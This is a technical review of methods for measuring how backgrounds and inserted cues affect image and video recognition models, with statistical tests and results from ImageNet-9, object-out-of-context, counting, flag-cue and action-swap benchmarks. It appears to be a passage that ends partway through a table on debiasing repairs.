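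The same pattern of answers can score well or badly depending on the mix of questions. In the desk scenes, accuracy is 20 points higher than elsewhere when the keyboard is present and 25 points lower when it is absent. If the keyboard is present in half the questions, the two effects nearly cancel, and accuracy is 75% in the desk scenes and 77.5% elsewhere. But if 90% of the desks in a benchmark have a keyboard, the desk-scene rates give 87% accuracy, while the rates from elsewhere would give 71.5%. A bias toward answering "yes" can therefore add 15.5 points to a score even if the model is no better at telling whether a keyboard is present.

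A model can therefore also show reliance on the scene while d′ stays the same. Mohammad and Younis measure scene reliance with questions about absent objects, using a question about an unrelated absent object as the control. In the keyboard example, this would give roughly 40% − 15% = 25 points. The subtraction removes the model's general tendency to say "yes", but keeps any increase in that tendency caused by the scene. Computing d′ also requires questions about present objects in the same kind of scene.

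Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, found a clear case of two models with equal sensitivity but different biases. They showed models a video, sometimes with the moment of a kick or throw cut out, and asked whether a frame of that moment had appeared. Qwen2.5-72B was right 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, and both had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.51. But the bias (c) was +0.08 for Qwen and −0.70 for Gemini, which answered "yes" for 83% of the frames that had appeared and 67% of those that had not. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 60 clips, but the two models differed greatly in how often they answered "yes".

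The formulas fail if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who overlook unexpected objects, added 0.5 to every count before computing the rates, so x "yes" answers out of n questions give a rate of (x + 0.5) / (n + 1). A model that answers "yes" to all 50 questions then has a rate of 99% instead of 100%.

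Signal detection theory fits language models only approximately. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that attempts to make models favour one answer mainly moved the response bias and left sensitivity roughly unchanged, as the theory requires. However, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, altered both bias and sensitivity. Testers should keep the temperature and the wording of the question fixed across versions.

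A change in c alone also doesn't show where in the model the cue acts. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter. In their simulation, the tails changed the perceived length but not the observer's standard for answering "long", yet the illusion appeared entirely in c. By the same reasoning, a desk might make a model represent a keyboard that isn't there, or it might only lower the evidence the model needs before it says "yes", and both could produce identical hits and false alarms. Experiments on people haven't settled the matter either. Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, found only a shift in the decision criterion, while *Prior probability cues bias sensory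 encoding with increasing task exposure* reports effects on the sensory signal.

### Comparing the same items

Because all the versions come from the same items, the tester can compare answers item by item. The 25-point loss in the invented test might come from these counts:

| | Right with contradicting cue | Wrong with contradicting cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on neutral version** | 80 | 60 |
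| **Wrong on neutral version** | 10 | 50 |

Of the 200 items, 60 flipped from right to wrong and 10 flipped from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by (60 − 10) / 200 = 25 percentage points, while the flip rate, which counts changes in either direction, was 70 / 200 = 35%.

Accuracy can change little even when many predictions flip between right and wrong. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate buttons and other items on a computer screen. Changing the screen's visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, but 378 became wrong and 320 became right, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

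Some answer flips are random, since many models give different answers when asked the same question twice. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and found that most of the commercial models it checked changed their answers about as often when the order stayed the same as when it changed. A tester who reports flips therefore also needs to repeat the neutral version and count how many answers change without a cue.

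Repeated runs can also show that flips are real. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) asked language models each question 20 times with irrelevant context and 20 times without. It then split the runs into halves and found that the change on each question in one half correlated with the change in the other, at 0.73 on average for one benchmark of exam questions. The context was therefore affecting particular questions consistently. But different models had almost no affected questions in common, so averaging over models would hide the effect even more.

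McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. It ignores items whose result stayed the same:

McNemar statistic = (flips to wrong − flips to right)² / (all flips)

If the cue did not affect accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here it is 50² / 70 = 35.7, so chance is a very poor explanation for the change.

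When there are few flips, an exact test based on coin-toss probabilities is an alternative, but it is overcautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In one of their examples, eight changes split seven to one. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version gave 0.039, so only the mid-p result was below the usual 0.05 threshold.

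A tester can use a paired bootstrap to estimate the size of the loss, which the test doesn't measure. The bootstrap draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps each item's versions together. The tester computes the loss for this new set, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. For the counts above, the interval would run from about 18 to 32 points. Treating the neutral and contradicting versions as unrelated samples would widen it to about 16 to 34. The same procedure works for the gain, the swing and inflation.

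*Lost in the Request* (2026) points out that the bootstrap gives p-values that are too small when few answers flip. Suppose only five of 200 answers flip, all from right to wrong. Almost every resample contains at least one of the five, and none contains a flip from wrong to right, so the bootstrap gives a p-value of about 0.013. The exact McNemar test gives 0.063, the chance that five coin tosses all land the same way.

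Flips in both directions also determine how many items a test needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, it is

items needed = 7.85 × variance of the paired difference / (difference)²

In a cue test, the variance of the per-item change in accuracy is the flip rate minus the squared loss, with both as proportions. Detecting a 5-point loss takes about 460 items if 15% of answers flip, but about 1,090 if 35% do. A test of 200 items can easily miss a loss of that size.

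These calculations treat the items as independent, but ten gulls pasted onto the same forest are not, since one odd feature of that forest could affect all ten. Kotawala found that the data could not reliably separate four of nine pairs of neighbouring leaderboard ranks, and that this rose to six after allowing for the subject area of the exam questions. A cue test should likewise resample whole groups, such as all the items that share a background or come from one original photograph.

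### Keeping only the items a model already solves

Some tests keep only the items that the model answers correctly without a cue, then measure susceptibility, which is how often a cue overturns a correct answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues started with 100 polygon scenes and kept the 50 that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly without cues. When they added misleading marks, the model switched to the suggested answer on 44 of the 50. Difficult pictures are unlikely to explain these errors, since the model had named the right colour in the same scenes without the marks.

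But selecting only the items that the model answers correctly without cues hides any inflation, because a helpful cue cannot raise accuracy above 100%. Across all 100 scenes, marks that endorsed the right answer raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 91%, and misleading marks lowered it to 4%. The 41-point gain came from scenes that this selection removes. Inflation comes mostly from such items, which the model gets right only because the cue gives it the answer.

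Selecting only the items the model solved can also exaggerate the loss. In the invented test, the model solved 140 neutral items, 20 of them by lucky guesses among four options. If it guesses again on a second run, it will get only about five of those 20 right. Its accuracy on the "solved" items then falls from 100% to 89% even without a cue. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes the same error in psychology, where researchers select participants or trials by their results and then treat the selected scores as accurate. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* notes that extreme scores, high or low, tend to be more moderate when the measurement is repeated.

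Turning off a model's randomness only partly solves the problem, because a harmless edit can also change a lucky guess. A better method is to select items with one run and take the baseline from another, or to apply the matched control edit to the selected items. Rahimiakbar and colleagues largely avoid the problem in their main comparison because it is between two cued conditions on the same selected scenes.

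Models are also hard to compare on solved items because each model solves different ones. *CORE* (2025), which put irrelevant concepts in front of mathematics exercises, reported results both on each model's own solved set and on the set that all four models had solved. Each model had solved between 65 and 78 of the 140 exercises, but only 48 were common to all four. The models' own sets contain different questions, and a stronger model's set probably includes harder ones. The common set is fairer but leaves out everything the weakest model could not solve. Reporting accuracy on all the items alongside either set avoids both problems and also shows the gain in accuracy.

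## Results for objects in photographs

### ImageNet-9

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to measure how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. The classifiers they tested are now old, but their method of separating the effect of a background from the effect of editing the image is still useful. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection for training and testing classifiers, and sorted them into nine broad classes: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish. The test set has 450 photographs per class, with eight versions of each photograph.

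The table gives the accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, one trained on the original photographs and the other on versions with random backgrounds. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Version of the photograph | Trained on originals | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
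| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Background with the object's outline filled in black | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| Background with a black box over the object | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Background with that box filled by more background | 40.5% | 14.6% |

A background from the object's own class is an aligned cue, and one from the next class is always a contradicting cue. The classifier trained on original images is 25 percentage points more accurate with the aligned background than with the contradicting one. If a black background counts as neutral, the aligned background raises accuracy by about 11 points and the contradicting one lowers it by about 14.

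Xiao and colleagues define the background gap as accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus accuracy with random-class backgrounds. The same-class swap is the control because it leaves the same pasting flaws as the random-class swap but keeps the background's cue to the class.

This control makes a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random-class backgrounds. Another, trained only on a larger set of photographs from the nine classes, scored 96.3%, 89.9% and 75.6%. The background gap, the drop from same-class to random-class backgrounds, was therefore 6.0 points for the ImageNet network and 14.3 for the nine-class network. Without the control, the two would seem to depend on backgrounds equally, because both lost about 20 points between the original photographs and random-class backgrounds.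 Most of the ImageNet network's loss came from the pasting itself.

The gap was 6 to 14 points for all the networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for all those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why it was smaller for the ImageNet networks. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more photographs hardly changed it.

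The accuracy gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds probably understates how much a background can mislead a model, because about one in nine random-class backgrounds should match the object's class by chance. The classes are also so broad that a "same-class" swap can put a woodpecker on the open sea.

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on the three versions without an object. These networks classified between 40% and 50% of the original photographs correctly. Some of this accuracy came from the size and shape of the missing region, which give clues about the object, rather than from the scenery. A network trained only on objects against black, with no natural backgrounds, still scored about 23% on the versions with a missing box.

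For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, since the researchers could try many backgrounds for each object. The most misleading insect background fooled the classifier on 52% of non-insect objects, and most others fooled it far less often. In the original photographs, only about 3% of all answers fitted the pattern of a background misleading the classifier about an object it could otherwise recognise.

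Backgrounds helped the classifier much more often than they hurt it. It got about 35% of the photographs right in the original but wrong when the object was on a background from a random class, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that it needed the background for these. That figure is probably too high, because it has no same-class control and moving objects to a different background from their own class already lowered accuracy by 12 points.

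Training on random backgrounds almost eliminated the background gap. It raised accuracy on random-class backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5% and on next-class backgrounds from 48.8% to 71.1%, but lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. A third network, trained on pasted pictures with same-class backgrounds, could still learn from the background, but it scored only 75.0% on the originals. Most of the 13-point drop may therefore come from training on pasted pictures instead of whole photographs, and less of it from ignoring a useful cue.

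### Moving objects gradually out of place

ImageNet-9 compares backgrounds that match the object's class with backgrounds that don't. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) examines the cases in between using ImageNet-OOC1k, a dataset of objects placed on backgrounds at many distances from the object's class.

They measured distance with trained classifiers. The last step of an ImageNet classifier stores a list of numbers, or weights, for each class, which determine how strongly each visual feature counts toward that class. Two classes with similar weights depend on similar features. If w(a) and w(b) are the weights for classes a and b, then

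distance(a, b) = 1 − [w(a) · w(b)] / [|w(a)| × |w(b)|]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, which makes the distance zero. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them.

A background has no ImageNet class, so the researchers give it the class of the object they erased from it. If the original photograph showed a hen, a duck pasted into the empty yard would count as close and a television as distant. The measure compares the new object with the old one and does not directly measure whether the new object belongs in the scene. Bersch and colleagues have not tested whether the measure agrees with human judgements of similarity.

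The 953,862 pictures were made by pasting objects from 918 classes onto 260 backgrounds. The position and size of each object were random and did not depend on the distance. Because every picture was made this way, any loss of accuracy from pasting should be about the same at every distance.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, which included older convolutional networks, newer vision transformers and CLIP. It was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the 25 most distant classes than on the 25 closest, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

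Some of this drop has nothing to do with backgrounds, because certain objects are harder to recognise anywhere and might appear more often at large distances. When Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the average difficulty of each cut-out and each background, and for size and position, the drop shrank to 9.9 points but remained clearly above zero in every model. This adjusted figure is a fairer estimate of the effect of distance itself.

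The backgrounds also affected the models' answers when the object had been erased. Six representative models named the erased object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one, compared with about 3% when the labels were shuffled. An empty yard, for example, seems to suggest farmyard birds in general, which would help a model recognise any of them.

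### Backgrounds that help distant objects

The steady decline is an average that many individual backgrounds do not follow. Bersch and colleagues calculated the correlation between distance and the accuracy of five classifiers for each of the 260 backgrounds. It was negative for 184 and positive for 76, so on 29% of backgrounds accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the scene.

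Some of those 76 backgrounds may have no real trend. The correlation was 0.5 or less for 51 of them, and a background with no effect would have a positive correlation about half the time. But the correlation was above 0.5 for the other 25, and if the scores varied independently, chance would produce only about three correlations that high.

Accuracy mostly fell with distance in natural scenes, but exceptions were more common in places such as roads and rooms. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations, whereas many kinds of object are plausible in a room. This could explain why accuracy would stay flat as distance increases, but not why it would rise. Another possibility is that rooms contain other objects from nearby classes. If a computer mouse is pasted onto a desk with a real keyboard and monitor, a classifier may label the image "monitor" and be marked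 wrong, even though the image contains one. An elephant pasted onto the same desk would have no objects from nearby classes around it.

Whatever the reason, a tester who chose only a few backgrounds could easily get the wrong impression of a model.

### Is the distance measure circular?

The distances come from classifiers, so they might only reflect how those classifiers make mistakes. The fall in accuracy would then result partly from how the distances are measured.

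Bersch and colleagues tested in several ways whether the result depended on using the same models both to define the distances and to measure the drops. If it did, the eight tested models that had helped define the distances should show the largest drops. Their average drop was 15.4 points, compared with 17.2 for six related models that had not contributed and 13.3 for 21 models from other families.

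They also measured each contributing model's drop using distances from its own weights, and then using distances from the others. For seven of the eight, the average drop was almost the same, at 11.4 points with their own distances and 11.1 with the others. ResNet-101 dropped 24.3 points with its own distances and 10.9 with the others. However, its distances also produced an average drop of 20.5 points in the other 34 models, so they seem to separate easy pictures from hard ones unusually well for models in general.

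In a stricter test, Bersch and colleagues took three networks that had learned from images without labels, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and calculated new distances from the classifier's weights. The new ranking of class pairs correlated only moderately with the original (0.50), but accuracy still fell by 12.0 points.

These checks make it unlikely that the decline is an artefact of the original ten classifiers. But other reasonable measures of distance gave different results. When distance was based on how similar the photographs of two classes looked, accuracy fell and then rose, ending about 2 points above where it started. Distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, also gave a U-shaped curve. With distances based on CLIP's representation of class names, average accuracy dipped and then rose above its starting point.

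Accuracy falls as objects become less related in the features that classifiers use to tell classes apart, but it does not fall steadily as they become less related in meaning. Bersch and colleagues' description of the decline as a response to "semantic distance" is therefore too broad. The features may include backgrounds. If a classifier has learned to associate both gulls and pelicans with water, the two classes will have similar weights partly for that reason. A gull on a pelican's background would then be easy to classify because the classifier already uses water to recognise gulls. That would still be a real effect of context, but the distance would measure shared cues more than how strange a scene is.

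### Evidence that does not reach the answer

A classifier could fail on an unusual background because it never detects the object, or because it detects the object but gives the background more weight. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to distinguish these two causes. This network divides an image into 196 small squares, or patches, and processes them through a series of layers. A separate summary collects information from the patches and determines the answer. The researchers applied the network's final classification step to each patch to find the class the network would assign from that patch alone.

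Bersch and colleagues ran this analysis on 75,000 of the pasted pictures. The network classified 57.2% correctly and misclassified another 14.1% even though at least 20 patches indicated the right class. They call these cases "found but lost", and they account for about a third of all the errors. In these cases, the network usually ranked the correct class second. In the last layer, the patches moved closer to the correct class while the summary moved away from it.

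In the other two-thirds of the errors, few or no patches supported the right class. These errors account for most of the fall in accuracy with distance. Errors in which the model found evidence for the right class but lost it at the final step changed only modestly.

To find out whether the lost answers were recoverable, Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that swaps the network's first and second choices when three conditions hold:

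- The patches that suggest the second choice form a tighter cluster than those that suggest the first.
- The two choices have similar scores.
- The two classes are far enough apart that the swap isn't between, say, two kinds of sparrow.

An object usually occupies one area of a picture while its background is spread out, so a tight cluster suggests an object. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net accuracy gain of 5.7 points.

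That gain is an optimistic estimate because the researchers chose the rule's thresholds using the same pictures. The rule added between 0.9 and 1.9 points when applied unchanged to four other transformers. In the smallest, it spoiled more correct answers than it recovered found-but-lost ones, and the total was positive only because it also corrected other errors by luck. Bersch and colleagues present the rule as a way to study the errors, not to repair working systems, which seems right. All the gains were measured on pasted pictures, where the background is often misleading. The background usually helps in ordinary photographs, so overruling it there could do more harm.

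### Naming objects in a scene

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked six vision-language models to name the object in a region of a photograph, given the region's coordinates. The models were KOSMOS-2, Molmo-7B, xGen-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. An inpainting model had replaced the original object, such as a laptop in an office, with another laptop or with something that fitted the office well, moderately or badly.

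On average, the models named about 80% of the original objects and of replacements of the same kind. They named about 50% of the different objects that fitted well and about 40% of those that fitted moderately or badly. Most of this difference can't be due to the scene, because the largest drop is between replacements of the same kind, such as a new laptop in an office, and different objects that also belong there. That drop probably reflects how easy each object is to draw and to name.

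Merlo and colleagues also covered parts of the pictures with random noise, which is a better test because the object stays the same. Averaged over the models, hiding the scene improved recognition of objects that fit it poorly, and more noise helped more. When the noise covered the object instead, a visible scene helped the models guess objects that belonged there. They conclude that a scene helps models recognize objects that fit it and distracts them from those that don't.

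The figures for the smallest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, show how much this depends on whether the object is visible. The table gives its accuracy with the heaviest noise. VISIONS is a separate set of real indoor photographs. Researchers physically put a fitting or unfitting object in the room, so inpainting can't have affected the results on this set.

| Photographs | Nothing hidden | Scene hidden | Object hidden | Both hidden |
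|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOCo, original object | 83.7% | 84.7% | 22.8% | 20.0% |
| COOCo, badly fitting object | 37.6% | 37.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| VISIONS, fitting object | 37.9% | 33.0% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| VISIONS, unfitting object | 22.7% | 22.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

When the object was hidden, a visible scene raised accuracy for objects that fit the scene and lowered it for objects that didn't, as Merlo and colleagues say. But the scene changed accuracy by 1 point or less in three of the four rows when the object was clear. In the fourth, fitting objects in VISIONS, a visible room added about 5 points. There is almost no sign that an unsuitable scene lowers this model's accuracy when the object is clear.

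With lighter noise, hiding the scene around an original object in COOCo raised accuracy from 83.7% to 88.9%, even though the scene fit the object. One explanation is that the noise marks the region in the question by covering everything else, so the model no longer has to find it from coordinates. The same effect could account for some of the improvement with badly fitting objects. Outlining the region in every version would control for this.

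### Two models that respond in opposite ways

The effect of a scene also varies between models. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) took 1,004 photographs of places such as kitchens, bedrooms and coasts, and replaced everything except one object with grey. Two models then had to pick the object from eight options.

| Model | Full scene | Object on grey | Gain from the scene |
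|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5-13B | 62% | 71% | −9 points |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 91% | 76% | +15 points |

The two models perform fairly similarly on grey backgrounds. Adding the scene makes one model worse and the other much better, so the effect of scenes would look very small if averaged over both.

Vilas and colleagues think the background distracts LLaVA and helps InternVL. The answer options probably also contributed, because the seven wrong ones were objects typical of the seven other kinds of place. A model that recognised a kitchen could choose the only kitchen object on the list without detecting it, so InternVL's 91% may include many answers inferred from the room. Wrong options from the same kind of place would prevent this.

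Vilas and colleagues also showed the models an object on a grey background and asked what kind of place it came from. InternVL named a place that suited its own answer for what the object was in 84% of cases, compared with 62% for LLaVA. InternVL seems to connect objects with places more consistently, which would make a visible room more useful to it.

LLaVA's lower score with the full scene could be due to clutter, which is a simpler explanation than a misleading background. A photograph of a kitchen contains many objects and the grey version contains only one, so a model that is bad at finding small things in crowded pictures would also do better on the grey version. Replacing the kitchen with an equally crowded but unrelated room would help separate the effects of clutter and context.

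### Counting the legs of a five-legged puma

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested counting with altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs, an Adidas-style logo with four stripes or a chessboard with a piece missing. Like CounterCount, their VLMBias benchmark alters pictures in ways that change the correct answer, so its main score is not a cue-injection result. However, they also removed the backgrounds from the altered pictures, which changes the context but not the correct count.

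Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.1%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version.

| Average of five models | With background | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 17.1% | 38.1% |
| Familiar answer | 75.7% | 35.1% |
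| Some other wrong answer | 7.3% | 26.7% |

Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. The improvement ranged from 12 points for o4-mini to 26 for Sonnet 3.7. The models gave the familiar answer much less often, but only about half of the answers that changed became correct. This supports the idea that the background triggers a remembered answer. It also means the models often still count badly when they don't rely on memory.

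Context may not account for all 21 points. Vo and colleagues isolated the objects in photographs and cropped the animals, but used code to redraw flags, boards and patterns without their usual surroundings or with very different ones. Cropping can make the counted parts larger, and a simpler drawing can make them easier to separate. Enlarging the same parts while keeping the surroundings would show how much of the gain comes from visibility.

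At least for animals, the models seem to contain the information needed to answer correctly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the part of vision-language models that processes images, and it counted legs with 95.3% accuracy. The models' answers about legs were right only 2.1% of the time on average. This resembles the found-but-lost errors in ViT-B/16, although a classifier trained to count legs can pick up information that a model has never learned to use.

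Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4 are similarly poor at counting. All these models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Flags beside food

In the experiments so far, the misleading context was mostly an ordinary scene. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues used a more explicit cue in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*. They collected pictures of 243 dishes, traditional clothes and musical instruments from 57 countries, and inserted the flag or a landmark of another country. For example, one picture shows adobo, a Filipino dish, with a Brazilian flag. The models had to name the item and its country of origin.

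The study covers 14 model settings from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, including GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. The commercial models did best, and Qwen3-VL came closest to them among the open models. Turning on reasoning mode brought no significant benefit, with or without the added cues.

Irawan and colleagues added the cues in two ways. In the simpler method, they placed a small picture of a flag or landmark in a corner of the photograph, where it did not cover the item. Flags lowered accuracy by up to 18.4 points and landmarks by up to 6.9. In the other, they used an image generator to make the flag or landmark part of the scene. Accuracy fell by an average of 17.3 points with the generator and 8.4 with the corner pictures.

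The study has no matched control, such as a flag of the correct country, but the landmarks partly serve as one for the corner pictures because they were the same kind of small insert. The much larger drop with flags suggests that most of the effect comes from the flag's meaning. The comparison between the two methods is less clear, because the generator may also have changed the food or clothing. The researchers gave a sample of 130 generated images an average quality score of 4.49 out of 5, and clothing was the least realistic.

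Irawan and colleagues also measured what share of wrong answers named the country that the cue suggested. Unlike the targeted error rate, this measure counts only the errors. The share tended to be higher where accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.76 across models and world regions. The researchers treat this as evidence that the cues caused the drop in accuracy. But some correlation is expected, because each time a flag changes a correct answer to the flag's country, accuracy falls and the number of targeted errors rises.

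Relying on the flag to name a dish's country is hard to justify only if the model recognises the dish. Accuracy at naming the country fell much more than accuracy at naming the item, which suggests that models often recognised the food and still gave the flag's country. The averages can't confirm this, because the country and item answers may have changed on different pictures. Counting the pictures for which a model named the dish correctly but gave the flag's country, such as "adobo" and "Brazil", would show how often this happened.

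## Results for actions in video

For a question about an action, most of the evidence is movement, while the place and the objects around the person are cues. A single frame contains no movement, but it is often enough to guess the action. For example, a person at the end of a diving board is probably about to dive.

Comparing a model's answers for a whole clip with its answers for one frame can show whether it uses movement. On *VideoNet* (2026), a benchmark of specialised actions, existing open models did only slightly better with the full video than with its middle frame, whereas GPT-5.4 improved significantly. The open models' small improvement doesn't prove that they rely on scenery, because a frame also shows posture, which can be enough to recognise a golfer in mid-swing. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) tested people and models on videos that keep an action's motion but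 not its appearance. People named the actions well above chance, but most standard video models trained on ordinary footage did poorly.

Neither comparison separates the person from the scene. To do that, a tester has to put the same moving person somewhere else.

### Moving a person into another action's scene

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, introduced the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) in 2022. Its Action Swap test works on Kinetics-400, a large collection of clips sorted into 400 actions:

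1. Software finds the person in every frame of a clip, such as someone bending backwards, and cuts them out.
2. The toolkit picks a different action, such as snowmobiling, and a random clip of it.
3. An inpainting model removes the people from the second clip.
4. The toolkit pastes the first person onto the emptied clip, frame by frame.

HAT gives two scores. Swap human accuracy is the share of clips for which the model predicts the person's action (bending backwards). Swap background error, a targeted error rate, is the share for which it predicts the background's action (snowmobiling). Across 74 action classifiers, swap human accuracy averaged 16.8% and swap background error averaged 29.5%. A random guess among 400 actions would match the background's action only 0.25% of the time, so the backgrounds clearly influenced the predictions.

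Chung and colleagues ran a matched control like the one in ImageNet-9, a swap into another scene of the same action. They also sorted the other actions by how similar their scenes were to those of the original action. The table gives the results for one typical classifier, SlowOnly with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Clip | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | |
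| Another scene of the same action | 68.2% | |
| Similar scene from another action | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Random scene from another action | 17.5% | 32.8% |
| Very different scene from another action | 14.8% | 38.8% |

Accuracy fell about 7 points from the original score when the background was swapped for a scene from the same action, and about another 51 points when it was swapped for a random scene. The 7-point drop is only a rough measure of how much pasting itself lowers accuracy, because the swaps use 5,631 clips in which the person is neither too small nor too large, while the original score covers all 19,877. Even so, pasting can't explain most of the loss with random scenes.

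However, the control is imperfect because the classifier could get many of the same-action swaps right without using the pasted person. When Chung and colleagues erased the people and left the scene empty, the same classifier still named the missing action in 54.0% of clips. The 68.2% result therefore shows that pasting does little harm to the picture as a whole, but not that the person's movement is still recognisable.

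These models often seem unable to recognise an action from the person alone. Their accuracy was around 20% when the person appeared against a flat colour. If that counts as the neutral version, a suitable scene adds nearly 50 points for the classifier in the table, and a misleading one takes away only a few, probably because there is little accuracy to lose.

Part of the reason may be how HAT cuts people out. It treats anything a person is holding as background, so it pastes someone drinking coffee into the new scene without the mug. The mug stays in the original clip, where it can lead the model to predict "drinking coffee" even after a different person has been pasted in. The background error therefore includes cases in which the model recognised an object that belongs to the action it named.

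### Vision-language models with five choices

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, December 2025) extended the test to newer kinds of model. It compared Slow-Only, a video classifier, with CLIP, the similar model SigLIP2, and the video language model InternVL3. When the first three chose among all 400 actions, each predicted the action that matched the background more often than the one the person was performing. The rates were 26.2% versus 11.7% for Slow-Only, 15.1% versus 4.3% for CLIP, and 20.0% versus 4.1% for SigLIP2.

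For a comparison with InternVL3, Zhou and colleagues gave every model five options: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones.

| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% |

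Zhou and colleagues conclude that all these models are biased toward the background, but that video language models are less so. The ranking seems fair for Slow-Only and InternVL3. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame, so their scores partly reflect the lack of motion information.

The size of the error is harder to interpret, because offering the background's action as an option makes the model more likely to choose it. Slow-Only's background error more than doubled, from 26.2% to 55.4%, when it had five options instead of 400. InternVL3-78B's 48.4% therefore can't be compared with the 29.5% average in the original HAT paper. A better baseline would offer the same five options but place the person in a different scene from the same action. Zhou and colleagues used only scenes from other actions, so their results don't show how much accuracy InternVL3 lost because of the wrong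 scene.

Papers also define the score differently. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) defines swap background error as the share of wrong answers, rather than of all answers, that name the background's action. By that definition, InternVL3-8B would score 82% and InternVL3-78B would score 89%. The larger model would look more biased, even though it names the person's action more often and the background's action no more often.

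In the table, increasing model size from 8 billion to 78 billion parameters raised accuracy on the person's action by 5.4 points and left the background error almost unchanged. Nearly all the improvement came from choosing the three random options less often. Giving InternVL3 more frames raised accuracy on the person's action and lowered the background error. This fits the idea that movement competes with the scene as a cue, though extra frames also give the model more chances of a clear view of the person.

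Some scenes were much more misleading than others. With all 400 options, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89.1% of the people pasted in front of a weather forecast. The rate at which it named the background's action was 75.4% for scenes of decorating a Christmas tree, 70.4% for cutting pineapple, 69.4% for ice skating and 68.1% for cleaning a toilet. It was zero for ballet dancing, playing the clarinet and washing feet. Zhou and colleagues explain that the worst scenes are distinctive and nearly always go with one action, while somebody might play a clarinet anywhere. The pineapple and the tree are also objects that people act on, not just scenery. Even in clips with the three backgrounds whose actions it never chose, CLIP named the person's action only about 11% of the time.

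### Repairs and what they cost

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training versions of Slow-Only from scratch on 50 of the actions. One version received only the cut-out person, while another received the whole video and learned how much weight to give the person and the background. They also trained versions on mixed data, in which half the clips were ordinary and half showed people pasted onto unrelated photographs of places.

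| Input and training | Ordinary clips | Swapped: person's action | Swapped: background's action | Mimed clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
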